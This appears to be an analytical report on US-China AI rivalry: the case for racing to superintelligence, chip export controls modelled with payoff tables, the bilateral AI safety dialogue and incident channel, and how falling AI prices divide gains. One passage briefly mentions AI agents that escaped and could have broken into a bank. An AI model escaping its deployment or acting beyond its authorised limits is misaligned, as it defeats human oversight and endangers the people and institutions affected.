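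If AI follows this pattern, the country that builds a new system first gains much less than the country that uses it best, and the second-place payoff B is close to A. Many Chinese officials seem to see AI this way. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not pursuing AGI.

Ding (2023) acknowledged the main limit of his evidence when he told the US Senate that his findings concern economic competition and have less bearing on other ways AI might affect national security. A weapon that disarmed an opponent could be decisive even if the rest of the economy had hardly changed. Ding's historical cases also come from periods when people had to learn to use each new machine. AI that could do the work of engineers would remove part of the delay this caused, though factories, power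 stations and laws would still take time.

So the two sides are partly describing different technologies. Ding's history is the better guide to AI that makes existing workers and companies more productive, and the race for that kind of AI is far from winner-takes-all. Forethought's argument deserves more weight for AI that replaces researchers and speeds up its own development, because that has no historical precedent. Even then, a military advantage over a nuclear power would require a way to stop it from retaliating. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, though they doubt that anyone can predict this.

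### The case for racing

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government could build superintelligence despite knowing the danger. Suppose the United States is about to build it and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If the United States holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese domination. A government that counts both as the end of the nation compares a 10% risk from building with a 20% risk from holding back, and builds, even though this endangers everyone else. A treaty would have to cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10% to change that decision.

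Cheating is a much bigger worry here than in ordinary arms control. A country that discovers its rival has secretly built extra missiles can usually build more of its own, but it may have no way to respond to a secretly built superintelligence if the first to build one really does gain a decisive advantage. A halt could also favour whichever government is better at keeping secrets, and Americans may reasonably doubt that theirs is. In the *Manhattan Trap* example, assuming a greater loss from being left behind raised the required trust from 11% to 72%, and few American officials would put China's reliability that high without inspections.

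Supporters of racing also argue for staying ahead. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States use part of its lead to work on alignment and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength, perhaps promising to share the benefits. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes that China wouldn't attack first, that it would accept American terms or its government could be overthrown without unacceptable harm, and that the United States would want to use its lead for safety. The last assumption is hard to reconcile with the argument that competition leaves no time to be careful.

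Faster development might have other benefits. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues accept that AGI could help to monitor arms control and make leaders less likely to misjudge each other in a crisis, though they expect the race towards it to be destabilising. A halt would also postpone whatever AGI could do for medicine and living standards, and people who died in the meantime would not benefit from a safer version later.

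The 20% in the example depends on what China is doing. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear, at least in public, to be racing to superintelligence. They cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that the story that China is racing came mostly from American companies and officials. Alibaba's roadmap is one company's plan, not a national programme. This evidence weakens the case for racing now, since an American sprint could prompt the Chinese programme it was meant to beat. The fear of cheating remains, because a secret programme would look much the same from outside as no programme.

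Racing makes most sense if a lead would be decisive, the winner would probably keep control of its superintelligence, and inspectors would probably miss cheating. The first two conditions are hard to combine, because the sudden leap that makes a lead decisive also makes control less likely. The third depends partly on the governments, which can catch cheating more easily while superintelligence still requires huge data centres. Fear of undetected cheating is therefore as good a reason to start negotiating inspections early as it is to refuse a halt based on promises. Neither country would have to stop until the inspectors were in place.

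## Chip controls and safety talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have not begun to negotiate a halt, but they discuss safety while each tries to limit what the other can use. On 19 November 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. The same day, an American rule took effect that makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power outside China. At the meeting the two countries acted as if they share a danger, but the rule makes more sense if their competition is close to zero-sum.

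Some American officials defend combining competition with cooperation. Gina Raimondo, who ran the chip controls as President Biden's commerce secretary, wrote in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026) that America had to "outcompete China on the technology itself" while working with it on the risks. The Chinese outlet ifeng reported that she told a forum in New Delhi the same month that no country could manage AI alone, and that she wasn't asking for its development to slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds a similar position. He said in June that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and by November he was promoting a dialogue with Beijing about shared dangers.

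Their position is consistent if the two countries can reduce the shared dangers without changing who is ahead. That seems possible for only some of the dangers.

### From a ban to a fee

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI, responded with slower versions that stayed within the limits. A year later the department tightened the limits to cover those versions, and Nvidia brought out a weaker chip, the H20.

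Policy changed direction twice in 2025. In April the government required a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia told investors that it had taken a $4.5 billion charge as a result, mainly for stock it could no longer sell, and had been unable to complete $2.5 billion in sales that quarter. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. In August the administration let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying. By October Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was saying that its share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the US government received 25%.

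A year later, the fee has not brought the customers back. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's view that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chips. The H200 was still the best chip that China could buy with a licence, but Beijing apparently preferred to do without it.

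### The market for rented chips

Chinese companies could use American chips without importing them, by renting them in data centres in other countries. The November rule is meant to stop this. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), explained that existing restrictions should not be "circumvented through remote computing arrangements". It also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, so Bessent's department helped write the new restriction in the same month that he was explaining the safety dialogue.

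Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a data centre now needs a licence to use advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Sellers also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to an American company, in which case they must report the sale. Data-centre owners in those five countries may lose Chinese tenants and wait longer for equipment, although they are not parties to the dispute.

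Chinese developers could lose much more. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely.

As a rough calculation, suppose each new Kimi model is three months behind the best American model at release, and the American frontier moves steadily. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its latest model is three to nine months behind, or six on average. If it releases one every twelve months, the range is three to fifteen months and the average is nine, so the rule would add about three months to the company's average gap. The effect would be larger if fewer chips also made each model worse, and smaller for China as a whole if other Chinese companies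 released models in between.

On 16 October, China proposed its own restrictions on exporting 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

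The Chinese draft therefore leaves open the kind of remote access that the American rule restricts. One likely reason is that Chinese companies need American computing power and want foreign users, so Beijing would gain little by cutting those users off. But the draft creates a licensing system that Beijing could tighten later in retaliation. Seth reported that Bessent had already warned in June that the United States would retaliate against attempts to "weaponise supply chains".

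### When it makes sense to refuse a sale

When a government blocks a chip sale, Nvidia loses the profit and the Chinese buyer loses the use of the chip. The government may still be right to block it, either because the chip could later harm its citizens or because it counts the buyer's gain as a loss.

Let G be what the United States gains from selling a batch of chips, including Nvidia's profit and any fee. Let C be what the chips are worth to China beyond their price, and H the harm they might do to Americans, for instance by helping China's armed forces or its hackers. With ψ as the rivalry weight, the United States should sell if

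$$G - H - \psi C > 0.$$

Suppose the chips sell for 100, cost Nvidia 30 to make and are worth 150 to the buyer. G is then 70 and C is 50. The table shows how the American government would value the sale:

| Security harm (H) | ψ = 0 | ψ = 1/2 | ψ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 45 | 20 |
| 30 | 40 | 15 | −10 |
| 50 | 20 | −5 | −30 |
| 80 | −10 | −35 | −60 |

H is an externality because neither Nvidia nor its customer pays for it. If H is 80, the government should refuse the sale even if it bears China no ill will. If H is zero, the government would allow the sale even at ψ = 1, because in this example the United States gains more from it than China does.

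That last result depends on chips being plentiful. If chip factories can't keep up with orders, Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else for about the same price, so selling them to China adds almost nothing to its profit. G is then close to zero, and even a small H or ψ is enough to justify a refusal. In a shortage, chips are also a directly rival good, since each one used in a Chinese data centre is unavailable to an American laboratory.

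A fee doesn't change any number in the table unless it raises the price China pays. If Nvidia absorbs a 25% fee, it keeps 45 of the 70 and the government gets 25. Nvidia would still want to sell when H is 80, although the country as a whole would lose 10. To make Nvidia take the danger into account, the fee would have to equal the harm, like the Pigouvian tax proposed for deals between AI labs, and there is no particular reason why the harm from a chip should be a quarter of its price.

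Officials usually give security as their reason. Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, which would count toward H. Calling a Chinese lead the "biggest risk" could reflect either H or a high ψ. It is hard to tell from outside which matters more, because a government with ψ at 1/2 and H at 50 refuses the sale, and so does one with ψ at 0 and H at 80.

The difference matters for diplomacy, because inspections could reduce H by confirming that a data centre did only civilian work. If they cut H from 80 to 30, the government with no rivalry would start selling, but one with a ψ above 0.8 would still refuse. So one way to find out what drives American policy would be to ask whether Washington would license better chips for data centres it could inspect.

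China's reluctance to buy the H200 can be rational for similar reasons. Buying from Nvidia takes orders away from Chinese chipmakers, and buyers who depend on American chips could lose access to them when policy changes. After the reversals of 2025, Chinese officials had good reason to expect another change. If they valued avoiding that dependence at more than 50 in this example, they would turn down chips worth 50% more than their price.

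### What a three-month lead can pay for

The best argument for the controls is that they preserve the lead that a leader needs to be careful, as the 2013 race model found. In his September essay, Amodei, whose company restricts access to its models in China, wanted to keep the chip restrictions but also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) noted. The United States would lose less by slowing down if China could not use the time to overtake it.

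The lead seems to be short. Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* to estimate that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December. In October, the research group Epoch AI (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

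These figures suggest roughly how much caution the lead would allow. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days after each new model. If each wait delayed the American frontier by its full length, a three-month lead would cover one 90-day wait, and a six-month lead would cover two. After that, American companies would be behind unless China had also slowed down. In Moonshot's case, the new rule might add roughly three months to the lead, enough for one more 90-day wait.

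But a lead makes a country safer only if its government and companies use the time to be careful. In September Trump agreed to an alert system for AI incidents but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He treated safety rules as a threat to the lead, although the argument for chip controls is that a lead gives the country room to adopt such rules. Anthropic, too, was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier while it called for AI development to be paced. Using the lead for safety would be a good use of it, but American leaders have done little of that so far.

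The controls' contribution to the lead is also hard to measure. A gap of three months after four years could mean that the controls have failed or, equally, that China would be level or ahead without them. Nobody knows how Chinese companies would have done with unlimited chips. Chinese companies also rented chips abroad, and Washington accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, so the controls have never been tested without such workarounds. The size of the gap is itself uncertain, because estimates depend on which skills the benchmarks measure and leave out unreleased models.

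Moonshot's forecast is better evidence in one respect, because it concerns the effect of losing chips rather than the size of the gap. It suggests that computing power limits Chinese developers. But it comes from unnamed sources, covers a single company and describes a complete loss of access, which the rule may not cause.

### Substitution and lost trust

Critics of the controls expect them to work less well each year. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from a Chinese chipmaker, which then has more money to improve its designs. Suppose that under the controls the United States loses 2 a year in sales and China loses 10 in the first year, but China's loss falls by 2 every year as its own chips improve. If rivalry is the only motive, the controls are worthwhile as long as ψ is above the American loss divided by the Chinese loss. That threshold is 0.2 in the first year,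 0.5 in the fourth and 1 in the fifth. From the sixth year on, the United States would still lose 2 a year while China lost nothing, and Chinese chipmakers might by then be competing with Nvidia elsewhere.

The shortage of H200 orders fits this account. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst quoted in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), said that the United States would not be able to constrain China's progress, but Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind". Ma and Bessent both have an interest in what they say. The shortage of orders shows that China wants to replace American chips, but Moonshot's worry about the new rule suggests that it can't yet do so, because Moonshot would have little to fear if Chinese chips were already good enough.

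Substitution matters more the later the most dangerous systems arrive. If they arrive within three years, a control that starts to fade in the sixth will have been in force when it was most needed, and will seem worth the lost sales. If they take fifteen years, the United States will have helped to create a rival chip industry and will have no leverage left when it most needs it. People who expect sudden progress therefore have more reason to favour controls than people who, like Jeffrey Ding, expect AI to spread slowly through the economy.

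The other objection is that controls make cooperation harder. In the race model, a leader that holds its rival back may make that rival more hostile and lose the safety it gained. Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay show how this could happen. According to Reuters, which Chen cites, Amodei argued that democracies should slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead over China. Xin Qiang of Fudan University responded that AI governance shouldn't become a way to lock in existing advantages. A foreign ministry spokesman said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hold back governance and serve nobody. ABC News reported that China also accused the United States of wanting a "monopoly of the AI industry".

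The mistrust is mutual. In *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismisses fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese state media call the same fears a tactic to help America. If each government thinks the other invented the danger, neither will accept a burdensome limit to avoid it, and both will see their competition as a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the real danger is.

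Still, the controls have not stopped the two sides from talking. The first official AI dialogue under Trump took place in September 2026, after four years of chip restrictions, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead on the day the latest restriction took effect. These talks are evidence that controls don't make all cooperation impossible. They provide little evidence about whether controls rule out more demanding cooperation, because neither government has publicly proposed any to the other.

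### A dialogue that began in the trade talks

In an earlier attempt at dialogue, officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Later that year, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to that point. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

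The delegations in Geneva were badly matched. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese group included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington saw them as a way to manage security risks. Both sides can benefit from a dialogue for different reasons, but a government that mainly wants good relations may be satisfied with a meeting that settles nothing.

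Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to try official talks on AI again. Chips were part of the background, and Fudan University recorded speculation after Huang boarded the president's plane during a refuelling stop in Alaska. Announcing the new dialogue, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two countries should work together to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials met four months later. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks, and argued for practical cooperation alongside competition.

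China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported this from a commerce ministry briefing that otherwise dealt with tariffs and new councils for trade and investment. Putting AI on the same agenda as trade makes it easier for a country to make a concession on safety in return for one on tariffs, but a quarrel about tariffs could also interrupt the safety talks.

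Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same sentences with "AI" in place of "SI", and gives the next exchange as "in November 2026". The AI item is seventh of the eight on China's list.

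The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence," so this agreement was not about superintelligence as campaigners for a ban use the word. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the term. China's published list doesn't use it.

Apart from the name, the two texts match closely, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording. They commit each country to exchange views and set up a channel. Neither defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or limits what anyone may build. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University had predicted a week earlier, in the ABC News article, that a formal agreement might be "near impossible" but that the two leaders needed only to acknowledge that AI endangered both countries, a modest standard that the visit met.

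### What each side reported from Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. He added that "our interests will not always coincide". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that none of this included a commitment to slow AI development.

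Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen lasted about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the warmth between the two leaders and their remaining disputes over chips. A consultant quoted in the article thought both sides might start with something easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. The two countries' tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

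The day after the meeting, Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But he also described the agreement more narrowly, as a ban on letting AI act alone in "major military actions". Under the narrower version, an AI system could still choose and attack a single target without human approval if the attack didn't count as major.

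China's published accounts don't mention a military agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". In Yang and Wang's (2026) fuller Chinese-language account for Xinhua, Trump lists superintelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation, but the account doesn't mention military decisions either. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

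Bessent may have been right despite China's silence, since Xi's general phrase could include military systems and Beijing may prefer not to publish a commitment that its officers would have to interpret. But only one side has described the understanding, and in two versions, so neither army has much reason to change its plans. The understanding would be stronger if China repeated it in its own words, or if the two militaries included it in the agreement on crisis communication that they promised in September to conclude as soon as possible.

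The presidents met three times in 2026, but the published record contains no agreement to slow AI development, cap computing power or model abilities, allow inspections, or change the chip controls in exchange for safety measures. Bessent said that competition had "nothing to do with" the military understanding, and that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

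### Why a warning is easier to agree on than a limit

Governments can agree to warn each other about accidents without giving up much. A report causes the sender some embarrassment and perhaps reveals something about its technology, but it doesn't require anyone to stop work. Both countries take on the same obligation, and a warning doesn't change which one is ahead.

A warning also helps the country that sends it. If the OpenAI agents that escaped in July had broken into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the break-in was an accident or an American attack, and might have retaliated if they mistook it for an attack. An early call from Washington would have protected Americans as well as Chinese.

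Suppose a country loses 1 by sending a warning, gains 3 because mistaken retaliation becomes less likely, and spares the receiver 4 in damage. It should then send the warning if 3 − 1 − 4ψ is above zero, which is true for any ψ below 1/2. Even fairly hostile governments would find this worthwhile without a treaty or a promise of a warning in return. If the sender got no benefit, each country would prefer to receive warnings and send none, and the channel would work only if repeated dealings gave both a reason to send them.

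A country that limits its AI development can lose a great deal if the other cheats, so an agreement on limits may depend on inspectors, as it did in the RAND game. A channel for warning each other about incidents does not need inspectors, because a country that gets no warning is no worse off than it was before the channel existed.

Limits also affect which country leads. If both countries stopped today, the United States would keep its lead, and China would have the objection that Xin raised. If the limit let China catch up before both stopped, the United States would lose the lead that Trump has promised to keep. The two governments could therefore fail to agree on where to stop, even though both gain from avoiding a disaster.

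The channel has weaknesses. A government may not report an accident that would reveal how advanced its secret work is, even though the other side would most want to hear about that kind of accident. It may also refuse to answer. According to the Pentagon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The channel also does nothing to make accidents rarer. If the main danger comes from the speed of development, the United States can no longer treat outcompeting China and working with it on the risks as separate policies, because competition creates the risk.

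Brookings lists the relationship between the dialogue and the chip controls among the questions that the two governments still have to settle. Chips could help connect the two games, because China has wanted licences for American chips and Washington could grant them in return for China accepting inspections. A chip that Nvidia has delivered to China is hard to take back, while the owner of a data centre in a third country can see how much power a customer uses and cut the customer off for breaking the terms. Rented computing power would therefore be a better offer than the H200, and Washington could make that offer through the licences that the November rule requires.

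## Falling prices: how the gains divide between developers, chipmakers and users

Nvidia sells chips to rival AI companies and can profit whichever of them wins. Those companies compete for the same customers, partly by cutting prices. A price cut moves money from the seller to people who were already buying, and that part is zero-sum. It also brings in people who wouldn't have paid the old price, which creates gains that didn't exist before. How much each party ends up with depends largely on the number of sellers at each stage of production.

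### A market with ten users

Suppose ten people have a use for an AI model. The most eager would pay up to 100 a year for it, the next 90, and so on down to 10. Training the model costs 40, and running it costs 10 a year for each user.

A company with the only model makes the most profit by charging 60. Five people buy, and the company makes 50 on each, which leaves a profit of 210 after it pays for training. The buyer who values the model most pays 60 for something worth 100 to them, a gain of 40. The next buyer gains 30, and the five together gain 100. This is their consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would pay and what they do pay.

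Now a second company spends 40 on training a nearly identical model. Users don't mind which one they get, so the companies undercut each other until the price settles at, say, 20. Nine people buy, and their surplus is 360. The outcome is positive-sum, because the total gain rises from 310 to 370 even after the cost of training a second model. But it isn't a Pareto improvement, because the first company's profit falls from 210 to 5.

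Suppose next that both companies depend on one chipmaker, which supplies everything needed to run the models. Serving each user costs the chipmaker 10, but its most profitable price is 50. The AI companies add their usual 10, which brings the price back to 60.

| | Price | Users | Consumer surplus | AI companies' profit | Chipmaker's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI company | 60 | 5 | 100 | 210 | 0 | 310 |
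| Two AI companies | 20 | 9 | 360 | 10 | 0 | 370 |
| Two AI companies, one chipmaker | 60 | 5 | 100 | −30 | 200 | 270 |

The chipmaker's 200 is a rent, meaning income beyond what it needs to keep supplying chips. Users are no better off than they were with a single AI company, and the AI companies' investors must cover a loss of 30. Competition between AI companies therefore helps users much less if a supplier further up the chain has no competitors.

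Market share is zero-sum between OpenAI and Anthropic, but both can earn more revenue when the market grows. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue grew 18% to $6.7 billion while Anthropic's grew 144%, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). If these two had been the whole market, OpenAI's share would have fallen from about 55% to 37% in three months, despite record revenue. In the third quarter, both companies' revenue grew by nearly half and their shares hardly changed. These shares are rough because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own portion of some such sales.

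### How fast prices fall

Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks over three years. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

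That example is a 725-fold fall, which is unusually steep: the average rate would give less than 50-fold over the same period. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists an even wider range of estimates, from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. All of them show prices falling, but no single figure is reliable.

The timing of the price drops is a sign of competition. The cost of a given score falls by 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches it, but by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before rivals and better technology bring the price down.

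One of their readers, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in prices. The objection is good, but it probably doesn't change the rate of decline much. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. If AI companies had broken even three years earlier and all of them now lost money at OpenAI's rate, their costs would still have fallen about 10-fold a year, compared with 13-fold for prices.

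Another reader pointed out that businesses also pay for failed attempts and for people to check the results, and expected the cost of a finished task to fall much more slowly than benchmark prices. That seems likely, and it would mean businesses gain less than those prices suggest.

### What users say AI is worth to them

Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so sales figures are a poor measure of how much users gain. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. They offered each person one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. They then used the share who refused each amount to estimate how much money the average user would need to give up the tools for a month.

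Users valued generative AI at an average of $98 a month in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying the March figure by 115 million users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion. A later update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, estimates the annual surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, while the average valuation fell slightly.

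Most of this value goes to a minority of users. In March, half of users would have given up AI for about $11 a month. If everyone valued it at that amount, the surplus would be only about $16 billion a year. At the other end, 12% turned down $500, and the estimate caps the value for each of them at that amount, so the true total could be higher.

Answers to a hypothetical offer may differ from what people would do if the money were real. The survey also asks each person to give up AI while everyone else keeps it. Nearly half of the respondents use it for work, and some may value it mainly because their colleagues have it. That part of its value is a relative gain, which would disappear if everyone stopped using AI at once. The total also leaves out people who lose work to AI.

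Even so, users' gains far exceed companies' revenue. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with a forecast that consumers worldwide would spend $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025. For 2024, Collis compared a surplus of $97 billion with about $7 billion of American revenue and concluded that users received about 93% of the gains. That calculation treats all revenue as a gain to the companies, but much of it went on costs, so the companies' share was smaller.

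Users seem to keep so much of the gains because they can easily switch products. The survey's respondents used 2.6 AI products on average, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI. Someone who would need $124 to give up every chatbot might need very little to give up one of them, and no single company can charge much more than that smaller amount.

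The economist William Nordhaus found a similar pattern across the American economy after the Second World War. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, he estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation. Their share started at about 7% and shrank over time.

Investors appear to expect AI companies to keep a much larger share of the value they create than past innovators did. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that in November 2026, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion. If those valuations were only 2.2% of the value that the two companies will create, the total would be worth about $120 trillion today, so it's more likely that investors expect the companies to keep a larger share. Investors have been too hopeful before. Nordhaus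 calculated that the rise in the value of internet-era companies between 1995 and 2000 would have made sense if those companies could keep 90% of the surplus they created.

### Where the profits collect

The latest quarterly results show very different fortunes along the supply chain:

| Company | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10bn | −$10.9bn (adjusted) | −$1.09 |
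| Anthropic | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn | −$0.03 |
| Nvidia | $115.8bn | $77.5bn | $0.67 |

OpenAI had cut prices aggressively, and its loss per dollar of revenue was smaller than in the previous quarter, according to Jinrongjie's *OpenAI's quarterly revenue soars nearly 50%* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Wall Street Journal. The loss excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay.

Anthropic's result is closer to break-even than it may look. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that the company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and that $2 billion of its third-quarter costs were non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. Without those charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion that quarter. An AI company can therefore make money, but computing takes a large part of what it earns. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*,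 Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, more than half of its revenue.

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8%, so it sold its products for about four times what they cost to make. Some of that margin is a return on years of risky research. But Epoch AI notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and a margin that depends on such a shortage is largely economic rent.

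In the ten-user market, the chipmaker's profit came from users, but investors are paying a large part of this rent in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in less than a quarter as much as Nvidia, and much of Nvidia's revenue comes from companies building data centres for customers they hope to have later. This may also be why prices can fall for users while the chipmaker earns so much. Nvidia has already been paid, so the investors lose the money if the customers don't come.

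Competition has begun to affect chipmakers. Google designs its own AI chips, and Epoch AI found that the computing power of those shipped by its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing, lists Nvidia's expected gross margin for the next quarter as 71–72%, a small decline from a very high level.

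### What free models do to prices

An open-weight model is nearly a non-rival good, although running it takes chips and electricity. It limits what other companies can charge, because their customers could use it instead. Suppose the best closed model is worth 100 to a user, and an open model a few months older is worth 80 but costs 10 to run. The open model leaves the user 70 better off, so the user won't pay more than 30 for the closed one. If the open model improves until it is worth 90, that limit falls to 20. Users who have never downloaded an open model benefit too, because they pay less for a closed one.

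Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks that open models threaten the leading companies less than people suppose, because those companies' own models are quickly becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. If a closed model costs 2 to run and an open one costs 10, the closed model's owner can match the open model's price of 10 and still make 8. That may keep the leading companies in business, but open models still limit what they can charge, and every improvement in open models lowers that limit.

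The developer of an open model pays for training and can't charge for copies, so it needs another reason to release the model. It might sell computing time or want to weaken a rival that charges for a similar product. A chipmaker has a particularly good reason, because people who get a model free have more to spend on running it. An Nvidia filing summarised by secwatch.observer includes an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

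### Could one company keep the gains?

Companies can't lose money on low prices forever. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) points out in *AI and the Economy* that AI is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, which favours large firms and may concentrate the market. In the ten-user example, if training costs 60 instead of 40, two companies selling at 20 lose 15 each. Once one of them gives up, the survivor can go back to charging 60 and make 190. Low prices might therefore last only until one company has a monopoly. An open-weight model would limit the survivor's price, because people could go on running it even if its developer went bankrupt.

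Scarce chips can also protect leading developers, because a newcomer with an excellent model can't serve customers if established companies have already reserved the computing power. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, with the last payments due by 2045, and few newcomers could make a commitment like that.

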